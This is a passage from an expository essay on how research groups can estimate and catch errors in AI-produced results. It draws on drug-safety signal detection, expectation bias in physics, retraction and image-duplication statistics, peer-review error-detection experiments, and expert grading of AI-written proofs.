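For the single report, the shrunken ratio is 1.5/0.51, or about 3 instead of 100. For the eight liver failures, where chance would produce two, it is 8.5/2.5, or 3.4 instead of 4. The usual rule flags a combination if the lower end of the 95% range for the ratio's logarithm is above zero, which corresponds to a ratio above 1. This rule flags the eight liver failures but not the single report.

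### From a flag to a warning

A flag only marks a result for people to examine. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) lists the steps for handling a signal as detection, validation, confirmation, prioritisation, assessment and a recommendation. At validation, staff decide whether the evidence justifies further work. A national expert then confirms or rejects the signal. Confirmed signals go to EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which assesses them and recommends what to do.

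In 2025 EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. About two thirds came from screening EudraVigilance and most of the rest from the scientific literature. Staff closed 894 (74%), kept 99 under observation and had not finished reviewing 175. The other 33, about 3%, went to the committee.

The committee assessed 60 signals that year, including 27 that national agencies had validated. It recommended new product information for 26 of the 60, including eyelash growth with the cancer drug afatinib and appendicitis with the antipsychotic clozapine. One signal, about older people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal review of the vaccine. Another 12 needed only routine monitoring, and 21 were still open at the end of the year. The committee therefore acted on 27 (69%) of the 39 signals it had decided on.

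A new warning means the committee found the evidence strong enough to tell doctors and patients, but it doesn't prove that the drug causes the reaction. These figures also can't show how many of the 894 closed signals were real side effects. To estimate that, somebody would have to review a random sample of them again, as with the answers that Aletheia's verifier rejected.

Adding more people to the search doesn't necessarily help. From 2018 to 2025, EMA ran a pilot in which drug companies screened EudraVigilance for signals involving some of their own substances. Companies sent in 61 separate notifications. Regulators considered 13 of them valid and confirmed one.

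How early the flags come is harder to establish. EMA cites a 2010 study by Alvarez and colleagues, which tested the method on past reports, as evidence that it allows timely detection. But a flag that requires three reports can't come before the third one, and if doctors report 5% of cases, about 60 patients will have had the reaction by then. Experts also need time to assess the flags. In one round of screening at the Uppsala centre, they finished the last in-depth assessments up to 15 months after the flags.

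### Ranking flags by the quality of the evidence

In 2014 the Uppsala centre began to rank drug-reaction pairs with a score called vigiRank. The score is based on five factors: whether the number of reports is unexpectedly high, how many reports are detailed, how many are recent, how many include a written account of the case, and how many countries they come from. Scores range from 0.011 to 0.34, and a pair whose only strength is an unexpectedly high number of reports gets just 0.023.

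In *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017) compared the first round of ranking with the centre's earlier practice. Staff looked at the 194 highest-ranked pairs that they could assess, and six (3.1%) became signals that the centre sent to its member countries. From 2009 to 2013, when staff relied on the Information Component alone, 19 of 1,592 pairs (1.2%) became such signals.

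The experts received better cases under the new method. Staff sent a smaller share of pairs for in-depth assessment than before (9% instead of 14%), but a third of those became signals, compared with 9% under the old method. The comparison is imperfect because six signals are very few, and the staff and their working methods had changed in the meantime. Under the old method, staff also took every pair that crossed a threshold, while under the new one they started at the top of a list, where the yield ought to be highest. Even so, I think a research group should copy the idea and study a surprising result that has complete records, and that two different agents reached from separate data, before an equally surprising one with no saved output.

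### How the counts go wrong

Report databases don't record how many people took each drug. *Adverse event signals associated with targeted therapy plus chemotherapy in colorectal cancer* explains that analysts therefore can't use these databases to estimate anyone's risk. Analysts can only compare one set of reports with another, and both sets depend on what people choose to report.

Under-reporting does the least damage when doctors report the same share of cases for every drug and reaction. If they always report one case in 20, the ratio stays the same and the flag is just delayed. Doctors, however, report the reactions they suspect a drug caused. They wonder about a new drug when a healthy young patient develops a rare skin disease, but not when a 75-year-old has a heart attack, so a drug that causes heart attacks might never produce enough reports for a flag.

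Publicity has the opposite effect. Suppose a news story about headaches brings in 1,600 extra headache reports for the drug in the table. Headaches may now trigger a flag even if the drug doesn't cause them. The extra reports also hide the liver problem, because they raise the total to 2,000. The eight liver failures are then only 0.4% of the drug's reports, and the ratio falls from 4 to 0.8.

Reports about other drugs can hide a problem in the same way, an effect specialists call masking. If another drug becomes notorious for liver failure and draws 10,000 reports of it, the rate for "all other drugs" rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. The ratio for the first drug again falls to 0.8, although neither that drug nor its reports have changed. A working group of EMA and the national agencies has studied how much masking the large number of COVID-19 reports caused.

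One response is to compare each drug only with others used in the same area of medicine, as *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* tried for four drugs. This removes flags that merely reflect the patients' disease, but it can also hide a real side effect that similar drugs share.

The same working group has run pilots in which AI reviews the literature and judges individual cases. Its members proposed a fixed order for such tools: innovate, validate, then implement. Validation is particularly important for a tool that judges cases, because a consistent mistake could change the evidence for thousands of combinations. EMA also advises regulators to define objective criteria for selecting combinations where they can. A research group could follow that advice by writing down what it expects, and how large a departure counts as surprising, before its agents start work.

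### Where the expected value comes from

A research group could use the two-by-two table to look for faulty tools. Suppose there are 40 complaints about results that used a certain script, and 12 of them mention missing rows of data. Of 1,000 complaints about other results, 30 mention missing rows. The rates are 30% and 3%, a ratio of 10, so somebody should inspect the script. The group doesn't have to predict how often complaints will mention missing rows, because the complaints about other results provide the expected rate. But if every agent in the group used that script, there would be no unaffected results for comparison, and the script would not be flagged.

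For a single finding, such as a link between two genes, the expected value has to come from another source. It could be an earlier estimate, a forecast by specialists like those in the replication projects, or the output of a language model. AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, uses a language model for this and automatically selects which hypotheses to test on a dataset.

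AutoDiscovery asks a language model several times whether a hypothesis is true, runs an experiment on the data, shows the model the outcome and asks again. Suppose the model answers "true" in two of ten tries before the experiment and in all ten tries afterwards. The system turns the first set of answers into a probability distribution with an average of 0.25. Adding the second set raises the average to 0.59.

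Bayesian surprise is the distance between the model's old and new belief distributions. To calculate it, the system takes the logarithm of the new probability density divided by the old one, and averages this over the new distribution. Here the result is about 3.2, and it would be zero if the beliefs hadn't changed. The system counts a finding as surprising only if the average belief crosses 0.5, so that the model's judgment of the hypothesis switches between likely and unlikely. It then looks for more hypotheses near those that led to surprising findings.

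People with graduate degrees in science or engineering agreed that 67% of the findings from this search were surprising. When the system instead searched by asking the model directly whether a finding was surprising, the figure was 11%. However, people found 73% to 76% of the findings interesting and 78% to 80% useful, whichever of four scores had guided the search. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that "interesting" and "useful" are too vague to guide a search. It is also possible that surprise isn't a good guide to what people want to read.

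The system's predictions also went out of date, because it assessed each finding without taking earlier ones into account. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, asked experts about 76 flagged findings in neuroscience and social science. Earlier discoveries in the same run already largely implied 21 of them. When the team gave the language model the 25 most similar earlier results before each prediction, the number of surprises fell by about 37% overall. More than half of the original flags disappeared, but new ones appeared, equal to 16% of the original number.

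A group that doesn't update its expectations will waste readers' time on several versions of one discovery. But if it updates on a first finding that is wrong and that nobody has checked, the next ten that repeat the mistake will look unsurprising.

### Why surprising results are more often wrong

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a surprising result is wrong. In terms of odds, it is

odds that a surprising result is wrong = (wrong results ÷ correct results) × (share of wrong results that surprise ÷ share of correct results that surprise).

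In the running example, 500 of the 10,000 results are wrong and 9,500 are correct. Suppose 20% of the wrong results and 1% of the correct ones are surprising. The group would then flag 100 wrong results and 95 correct ones. A surprising result would have a 51% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% for a result picked at random.

That looks excellent for a group with time for 200 readings. It could read every flagged result, and those would include 100 errors, ten times as many as a random sample would. The other 95 flagged results would be genuine surprises, which are probably among the most valuable results in the batch.

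But the 20% is an average over different kinds of error. If the faulty data-cleaning script pulls estimates towards the expected value, all 100 flagged errors are among the 200 unrelated slips. The second ratio in the formula is then zero for the script's errors, so no surprising result contains one. Changing the threshold doesn't help unless the new threshold flags every result.

Success with the flagged results could even make the group too confident. After finding errors in half of the results they opened, its readers might assume that the unflagged ones were mostly correct. About 4% of those would be wrong, barely less than in the whole batch. If the group read 100 flagged results and a random sample of 100 unflagged ones, it would find about 51 errors among the flagged results and only four in the sample. Three of those four would come from the script, and tracing one of them to its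 cause would be more useful than finding all 51 errors among the flagged results.

### The charge of the electron

The physicist Richard Feynman gave the best-known account of this blind spot in *Cargo Cult Science* (1974). Robert Millikan had measured the electron's charge with falling drops of oil, and his answer was slightly too low because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later measurements rose gradually until they settled at the right value. He said that physicists looked for a mistake when they got a number far above Millikan's, but "didn't look so hard" when they got one close to his.

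The published record does not fit this story well. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists the values its author could find, given here in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The modern value is 1.6022.

| Year | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 and 1917 | Millikan, oil drops | 1.5920 |
| 1928 | Wadlund, X-rays | 1.5924 |
| 1929 | Birge, review of earlier work | 1.5911 |
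| 1929 | Bäcklin, X-rays | 1.5988 |
| 1931 | Bearden, X-rays | 1.6031 |
| 1935 | Three X-ray measurements | 1.6023 to 1.6030 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg, oil drops | 1.5850 |

The list has no new measurement between 1917 and 1928, and then the value jumps within about three years, rather than climbing slowly, as physicists adopt a different method. Bearden's figure was slightly too high, and a later oil-drop result was even lower than Millikan's. Only Wadlund's value looks suspiciously close to Millikan's, since Bäcklin's first result had a margin of error wide enough to include the modern value. The list is incomplete and doesn't show measurements that people discarded or corrected before publication, which is where Feynman's bias would operate. He may have been right about how physicists behaved, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

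Other episodes are better evidence. Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, describes the first precise measurement of the pressure of light, by Nichols and Hull, which agreed with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Others later found several mistakes in the calculations, including logarithms to the wrong base. Correcting these mistakes increased the disagreement with the theory to 10%. Jeng suggests that Nichols and Hull would have checked their arithmetic more carefully if the errors had pushed the result away from the theory.

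In another case, the American physicist Samuel Barnett measured a magnetic property of the electron and got 2.0 and 2.3. The correct value is about 2. He then heard that Einstein and de Haas had found 1.02, repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

Jeng also cites a review of 21 psychology studies, with about 140,000 observations, that compared what people wrote down with what machines had recorded. About two thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis. If errors in AI-written analyses also tend to favour the expected result, perhaps because an agent keeps debugging its code until the answer looks right, flagging surprising results will miss more errors than the simple calculation suggests.

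Physicists now often use blind analysis to guard against this. One group searching for free quarks had measured charges very close to the one third of an electron's charge that theory predicted. They then added a secret random number to their data and subtracted it only after finishing all the calculations. The new values were 0.19 and 0.25, which fitted no major theory. Readers of machine-produced results can similarly check the data and code before they see the conclusion, much as the graders of Kosmos's data analyses did.

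Results can also be surprising because they agree too closely. Jeng describes measurements of a ratio that every physicist knew should equal one. The results clustered so tightly around one that, given their stated margins of error, there was only a 1 in 200 chance of such close agreement. The faulty script might produce the same pattern. If its 300 estimates were independent and their margins of error were right, about 15 should miss the expected value by more than the 95% margin, even if every expectation was correct. If none did, something would be wrong, although no single estimate looked odd. Somebody would have to group the results by script to notice this, and margins of error that are too wide would also produce this pattern.

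## Retractions and corrections as a record of where scrutiny falls

Nobody assigns readers to published papers. Scientists read what interests them or what they need, a few volunteers hunt for mistakes, and journals mostly wait for complaints. Journals publish notices of some of the errors found this way. A correction fixes part of a paper, while a retraction means readers should not rely on the paper at all. The main list of these notices, the Retraction Watch Database, held over 68,000 retractions in November 2026, according to Retraction Watch, the news site that started it.

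A field can have many retractions because its papers contain many errors or because many people check them. A list of retractions can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody counts how many papers people read closely. Nobody kept that count for the release from which OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, either.

### How the rate has changed

In *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) examined 107 million papers from 1992 to 2021 and found that the share later retracted doubled about every 5.6 years, reaching 0.12% for papers from 2021. They stopped at 2021 because the median delay before a retraction is about two years. Medical Brief reports that a 2023 analysis by Nature put the rate above 0.2% in 2022, more than three times the rate a decade earlier.

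Computer science had about 4.5 times the overall rate in 2021, though uneven database coverage of its conference papers may exaggerate the figure. China and India also had about 4.5 times the overall rate, and the United States had about a fifth of it.

A country's retraction rate depends on how analysts count papers. Saudi Arabia had the highest rate in Nature's analysis, which counted a paper for every country where one of its authors worked. But *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) reports that 86% of the retracted papers with Saudi authors in its data also had authors in other countries. Small groups can also produce high rates. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (Baas, 2025) gives a rate of 66.7% for Senegal's most-cited scientists, which could mean two people out of three.

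### A few clean-ups supply much of the record

Oppenlaender examined 46,087 retractions at ten publishers from 1997 to early 2026. Hindawi, which Wiley now owns, accounted for a quarter of the retractions but less than 1% of the papers. The table shows six of the ten publishers.

| Publisher | Retractions per 10,000 papers | Median time to retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 4.0 | 1.5 years |
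| ACM | 5.7 | 6 months |
| Springer Nature | 9.1 | 1.8 years |
| IEEE | 17.7 | 6 weeks |
| PLoS | 26.8 | 4.3 years |
| Hindawi | 320.0 | 1.3 years |

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has a retraction rate that looks ordinary in the table, but 347 of its 354 retractions came in a single quarter of 2021, when it retracted two sets of conference papers, mostly over compromised peer review. The other seven amount to about one retraction per 89,000 papers. ACM calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high", and Oppenlaender considers this a more likely explanation for the low rate than unusually sound research.

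Such clean-ups also distort comparisons between countries. By Oppenlaender's counts, Hindawi and IEEE, a professional society for engineers, published 64% of the retracted papers with authors in China. There is little reason to doubt those retractions, but the ranking of countries might look different if other publishers had searched as hard.

A journal may have no retractions because it never looked for problems in its papers. Science Surf's *Retractions* quotes an analysis by Science magazine, which found that most of 12,000 journals had reported no retractions since 2003.

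### Looking at every paper

To separate how often papers contain errors from how closely people check them, someone has to examine papers that were not selected because of complaints. The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik did this by eye for 20,621 biomedical papers from 40 journals, looking for photographs that appeared twice but supposedly showed different experiments. Most of the photographs were Western blots, in which dark bands show the proteins in a sample. Two colleagues reviewed each suspected case, and the team counted only the cases on which all three agreed, about 90% of the total.

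Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, report duplicated images in 782 papers, or 3.8% of those they scanned. About 29% of the 782 contained simple repeats, which are often honest mix-ups. In the rest, someone had shifted, rotated or altered an image, which is harder to do by accident. At the time, the medical database PubMed listed 0.017% of its articles as retracted. Duplicated images were therefore more than 200 times as common in the scanned papers as retractions were in PubMed, although many PubMed papers contain no photographs.

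Earlier studies had found more retractions for misconduct in journals with high impact factors, whose papers attract many citations. But when Bik and colleagues scanned papers for duplicated images, they found fewer in these journals. The obvious explanation is that more people scrutinise papers in famous journals, so a larger share of their errors comes to light. However, the scan found only a weak link between impact factor and image duplication, and famous journals might attract other kinds of fraud that leave no duplicated images.

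Retractions and image duplication also followed different trends. The share of papers with duplicated images jumped in 2003 and then stayed near or above 4%, while the share of papers retracted would have roughly quadrupled between 2003 and 2014 at Venturini and colleagues' growth rate. For this kind of error, most of the growth in retractions over that period probably came from more checking or a greater willingness to retract. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) also credits better detection software for the recent surge in retractions. The 2003 jump in duplicated images is harder to explain that way, and Bik and colleagues take it as evidence that the problem itself had grown.

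The publisher PLoS has a retraction rate about two and a half times the average for Oppenlaender's ten publishers. But duplicated images were about as common at its largest journal, PLoS One (4.3% of the papers scanned), as at the other journals (an average of 4.4% over the last decade of the scan). So PLoS may correct its record more actively than most publishers, though its focus on biomedicine could also explain part of the gap.

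The two records agree better on countries, at least at PLoS. Authors in China contributed to about half of the PLoS One papers with duplicated images and to 47% of the papers PLoS retracted. For authors in the United States, the shares were about 25% and 21%. The two sets cover different years and kinds of problem, but there is no sign here that PLoS singled out one country's papers.

Bik and colleagues also checked 2,425 other papers by the first and last authors on 559 problem papers. Of these, 11.1% had duplicated images, nearly three times the rate in the original scan. Since problems often recur in the same laboratory, a journal that finds one bad paper has good reason to check its authors' other work.

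Later scans of narrower sets have found image problems in between a few per cent and 40% of papers. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports that a follow-up at the journal Molecular and Cellular Biology found problems in 6.1% of papers. The article itself found them in 40% of animal studies of one type of brain haemorrhage, and publishers had corrected few of the affected studies. Some of this variation comes from differing definitions. Another researcher reported duplications in 24.2% of papers from three cancer journals, while Bik and colleagues found them in 6.8% of papers from the same journals. His figure was higher because many of his cases reused a picture of the same experiment, which doesn't change the result.

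### Recalculating the statistics

Software can check some numbers in every paper it can read. The program statcheck looks for results of statistical tests, recalculates each p-value from the other numbers reported with it, and compares the two. If a paper reports a t statistic of 1.80 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.04, the recalculated p-value is 0.08. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result may not be statistically significant. However, 0.04 is correct if the researchers ran a one-sided test, and if one of the reported numbers contains a typing error, the recalculation doesn't show which one.

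Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight leading psychology journals. Half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an inconsistency that might have changed the conclusion. The average share of inconsistent values had stayed level or fallen since 1985, although retractions across science had become much more common.

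The serious inconsistencies were more common among p-values that authors reported as significant. One would expect this if researchers check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones, as some physicists seem to have done.

The Retraction Watch Database is little help in counting how many of these papers journals later corrected. It lists only 790 corrections at Oppenlaender's ten publishers. PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on a published paper, counts about 12,000 papers that drew comments before a correction, so the database must miss most corrections.

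### Who finds the errors

Volunteers do much of this scrutiny. Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* (2026) reports that 20,784 papers had PubPeer comments before they were retracted, about 35% of all papers retracted since PubPeer opened in 2012. The median time from first comment to retraction was ten months.

Well-known retracted papers are more likely to have drawn comments on PubPeer before their retraction. *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (deevybee, 2026) covers 800 papers with at least 100 citations that publishers retracted or withdrew between 2021 and 2025. Dorothy Bishop, the psychologist who blogs as deevybee, expected to find earlier comments on 10% to 20% of them but found them on 58%. Ten people made the first comment on 27% of the papers, and the true figure may be higher because many commenters use several names or none.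 If a few of these people lost interest, the retraction rate for well-known papers might fall even if the research got no better.

A comment before a retraction doesn't prove that the comment caused it. The biologist Paul Brookes tried to measure the effect of publicity by comparing 274 papers questioned online with 223 questioned only in private, as Digital Scholarship describes. Journals retracted or corrected the publicly questioned papers about seven times as often, according to Times Higher Education's *Online exposure ‘leads to higher research paper correction rate’* (2014). But people may have publicised the clearest cases. The privately questioned papers were also about three years older on average, as Retraction Watch's *Does publicly questioning papers lead to more corrections and retractions?* (2014) points out, and Brookes didn't release the list for others to check.

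Volunteers don't choose which papers to scrutinize simply by ease of access. Digital Scholarship's *Streetlight Effect in PubPeer Comments* describes a study in which free-to-read journals were 33% more common on PubPeer than elsewhere, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The databases seldom show whether a critic was a rival or a stranger, or how often authors report their own mistakes. Authors have reason to hesitate, since many people associate retraction with fraud. The US National Academies published a report in November 2026, *Corrections and Retractions*, partly to remove this stigma from honest errors (文, 2026, *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*). The Academies also ask journals to finish most reviews of complaints within 12 weeks and to disclose when they first learned of a problem. Few journals disclose this now, so nobody has good figures for how long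 they take to act.

### Organised fraud and automated scans

Paper mills, businesses that sell fake manuscripts to researchers, have made bulk searches more worthwhile because one mill can supply many papers with the same faults. In October 2026, IEEE retracted about 1,400 conference papers after an outside study found irregularities and prompted IEEE to screen its library, according to Research Information's *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review*. IEEE hasn't said a mill wrote them, but the same kind of search would work on papers from mills.

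The journal Bioengineered retracted 119 papers in the same month during an investigation of suspected paper mill activity (Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026)). These retractions do seem to reflect unusually bad papers, since a separate scan had found duplicated images in more than a quarter of a sample from the journal.

Another sign that software can find is the "tortured phrase", a strange paraphrase that a program has substituted for a standard term to evade plagiarism checks, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Papers containing these phrases offer a rough test of how publishers respond to similar evidence. By September 2026, PLoS had retracted 91% of its flagged papers, IOP Publishing 76% and Frontiers 54%, according to IRIT's *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles*. Some publishers don't register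 their retractions properly, so the list's lowest rates may be wrong.

Language models have added a new kind of error, the invented reference. Retraction Watch cites an analysis that found fabricated references in one of every 277 PubMed papers from 2026. That is about three times the share of 2021 papers that journals have retracted for any reason.

Language models can also look for errors, but with errors this rare, most of their flags may be false alarms. A model that caught every invented reference and wrongly flagged 1% of the other papers would flag nearly three sound papers for each bad one. A person can clear most of those by looking up the reference, but a specialist may need several days to clear a paper flagged for faulty reasoning. The GPT-5 checker flagged 99.2% of AI papers, so its flags barely help readers choose among them.

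### What attention misses

Unplanned scrutiny seems to work best on errors that outsiders can see in the published paper, especially when the paper is famous or the same fault appears in hundreds of others. It works poorly on a coding mistake in an obscure paper whose authors never shared their data. Even the scans mostly find visible faults. Bik and colleagues couldn't have seen a wrong number behind a bar chart, and they couldn't measure how many duplicated images they missed.

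*Retraction data are still useless* (2026), a blog post from the University of Regensburg, argues that retractions are far too rare to represent the literature, 40% to 80% of which it describes as unreliable. That range is debatable, partly because a failed replication doesn't prove the original study wrong. Even if the true figure is lower, the scans support the post's main point, because they found far more faulty papers than journals had retracted.

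The National Academies report recommends that journals look for problems themselves, which could include reviewing everything a journal has published. A research group with too many results to review could check a random sample to help interpret the complaints it receives. Suppose users report errors in ten of every 1,000 algebra results but only one of every 1,000 statistics results. Readers then study 100 random results from each field and find errors in five from each. The true error rates could still differ by a factor of three, but a tenfold difference would be very unlikely, so the gap in complaints probably comes mostly from differences in who reads the results. If the error rate in both fields were 5%, about 49 errors per 1,000 results would remain unreported in statistics and about 40 in algebra, even though algebra received ten times as many complaints.

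## Experiments on how many errors a careful reader finds

Comparing error rates in algebra and statistics works only if readers notice the errors in both samples. The simplest way to find out how many they miss is to plant errors and count how many the readers report. Medical journals have been doing this since the 1990s.

In 1998 Godlee et al. took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed that.

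*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a larger test run by the BMJ. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published papers, and about 600 reviewers agreed to take part. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008) reports that the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%, in the first paper. Some then took a one-day course or worked through a self-teaching package. On the second paper the trained groups found about three major errors and the untrained group 2.13, but six months later the difference was no longer statistically significant. A Cochrane review of ten studies concludes that training may slightly improve error detection.

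The 29% detection rate understates how often these reviewers would have stopped a bad paper. Most of them recommended rejection, and some may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to justify it. But a paper with nine major errors gives a reader nine chances to notice a problem, while many machine-produced results will contain only one error. For those, 29% may be more accurate, although unpaid reviewers probably read less closely than deep study requires. If readers detect 29% of errors and report none in a random sample of 60 results, the upper limit on the error rate is about 17%, instead of the 5% it would be if they caught every error.

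Planted errors don't seem to be unusually hard to find. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials.

### Reading the paper or reading the data

Sometimes readers miss an error because the evidence isn't in the paper. John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, checked 526 clinical trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020 (Carlisle 2020, *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*). He found false data in 67 of the 153 trials (44%) for which he had a spreadsheet of individual patients' measurements, but in only six of the other 373 (2%). His definition of false data covered duplicated rows, impossible values and incorrect calculations, so some of it may have come from honest mistakes.

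The gap between 44% and 2% exaggerates the benefit of the spreadsheets. At first Carlisle requested them only for trials that already looked suspicious. From early 2019 the journal routinely requested them for trials from seven countries with many submissions. Ioannidis (2020), in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, calls the 153 trials "a biased, select sample".

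A fairer comparison covers all trials submitted before and after the change, with or without spreadsheets. Carlisle found false data in 12 of 314 trials before (4%) and 61 of 212 after (29%). His choice of which trials to investigate can't explain that rise, because both figures cover every trial. A change in the mix of countries can't explain all of it either, because the count among trials from mainland China rose from 4 of 47 to 23 of 49. Unless the submissions suddenly got much worse, or Carlisle got much better at spotting problems, he had been missing most of the false data. He was the only assessor, though, and Ioannidis points out that nobody measured whether a second one would have agreed with him.

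Selection matters more for estimating how common false data is elsewhere. After the change, Carlisle also had spreadsheets for 29 trials from outside the seven countries, and his table shows false data in about 12 of them, close to the rate for the seven countries. But he considered only one of these trials fatally flawed, compared with most of the trials with false data from the seven countries.

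Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the later trials. Patient-level data was available for all 35 that were bad enough to warrant retraction, and Bramley and colleagues couldn't reliably tell those 35 from the rest by their manuscripts. Carlisle's statistical screen, which tested whether the patient groups in each trial were suspiciously similar or different at the start, missed 84% of the trials with false data at the threshold he considered.

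He missed problems even with the spreadsheets. In one trial he noticed repeated sequences of numbers only at the paper's fourth revision. Three submissions from the same authors shared some patients, with details such as age or height altered, and he saw this only when he looked at all three together. A group that gives each result to a different reader could easily miss that kind of error.

### People miss more when errors are rare

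People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues first tested this with simulated baggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People searching for rare targets wanted more evidence before they reported one, but they didn't get reliably worse at telling targets from harmless items. Professionals such as radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average may be too high. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*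 (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes missed rare targets mainly to wandering attention.

The effect also occurs in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a breast-screening service's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers during normal work than when six of them read the same 100 cases in one session.

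Searching an image takes seconds, so the effect may not carry over to someone who spends a day on a proof. If it does, the detection rate depends on the selection rule. In the running example, 5% of a random sample is wrong, compared with 30% of the results the risk score selects. Readers would then probably miss a larger share of the errors in the random sample, which the group uses to estimate its error rate. If the group corrected for missed errors using a detection rate measured on risky results, its estimate would be too low.

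Adding readers doesn't necessarily reduce the share of errors missed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which individuals missed more than half of the rare targets, and pooling more people's judgments did not lower the miss rate. If three readers each miss 60% of errors independently, a majority vote misses 65%. A group that followed up every error reported by at least one of the three would miss only 22%, but would also have to check more false alarms.

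### Planting errors on purpose

Many countries require airports to project fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. The screener learns at once that the weapon was fake, and screeners who miss too many have to retrain. A research group could similarly plant errors in the results its readers study, to keep them alert and measure their detection rate.

There is some evidence that planting known cases keeps people alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search screens of letters for a rare T or O and added screens with known targets. In one experiment this raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. But when the planted targets were all Ts, students got no better at finding Os, and vice versa. Similarly, planting mistyped constants might not help a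 reader notice a gap in an argument. Planting cases may also be no better than using two readers, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it didn't detect more cancers than double screening.

Planting errors is a simpler way to measure detection, but it takes many planted errors. Suppose a group mixes 20 results with planted errors into its readers' work, and the readers catch 14. The detection rate is then 70%, with a 95% range of about 46% to 88%. If the readers also report 8 results with real errors, the best estimate is that they read about 11 such results, but the uncertainty in the detection rate alone gives a range of 9 to 17.

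The measurement applies only to errors like the planted ones. A group could make the planted errors realistic by restoring mistakes it had corrected in earlier batches, but this would leave out mistakes that nobody had found. The group would also have to remove the planted results before another agent built on them.

### People checking AI-written proofs and code

The second round of First Proof, in June 2026, is a rare case in which several experts read the same AI-written proofs. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave ten unpublished research problems to four AI systems and received 39 solutions. About 30 paid referees met at Harvard for two days, and two or three of them graded each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected.

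The referees disagreed less than one might expect. The editors' summaries mention no solution that one referee would have passed and another failed, although Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that some answers were close to the pass mark. On one solution in computability theory, one referee wanted minor revisions and another found the proof essentially flawless. On a solution about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, the referees debated whether a major gap called for rejection or major revisions. One referee placed a third solution between rejection and major revisions.

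Two referees can miss the same error, so this agreement isn't a detection rate. The conditions were also unusually good for finding errors. The referees were specialists, could ask one another for clarification, and in several cases compared the AI's argument with a human solution. They had good reason to be suspicious, since 22 of the 39 solutions failed. Readers of a batch in which 5% of results are wrong would have less help and less reason to expect errors.

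The referees often saw solutions that worked out routine steps in great detail and passed over the hardest one. One solution was "generally lucid and readable" but had only a vague paragraph in place of its most crucial step. Another cited a real result but claimed it held everywhere, when it held only almost everywhere, an error the editors thought would be subtle for a non-expert. These cases suggest that readers should check the hardest step first and look up any theorem it cites. They don't show how much polished writing reduces the number of errors referees find. To measure that, researchers would have to give some referees a clear version of a faulty proof and others a clumsy version of the same proof.

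A larger collection, the Open Proof Corpus, has human verdicts on more than 5,000 AI-written proofs, and people judged 43% of them correct. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) gives the human judges' accuracy as 90.4%. In a random sample of 200 results from the running example, readers who misjudged 9.6% of both sound and faulty results would catch about nine of the ten errors and reject about 18 sound results.

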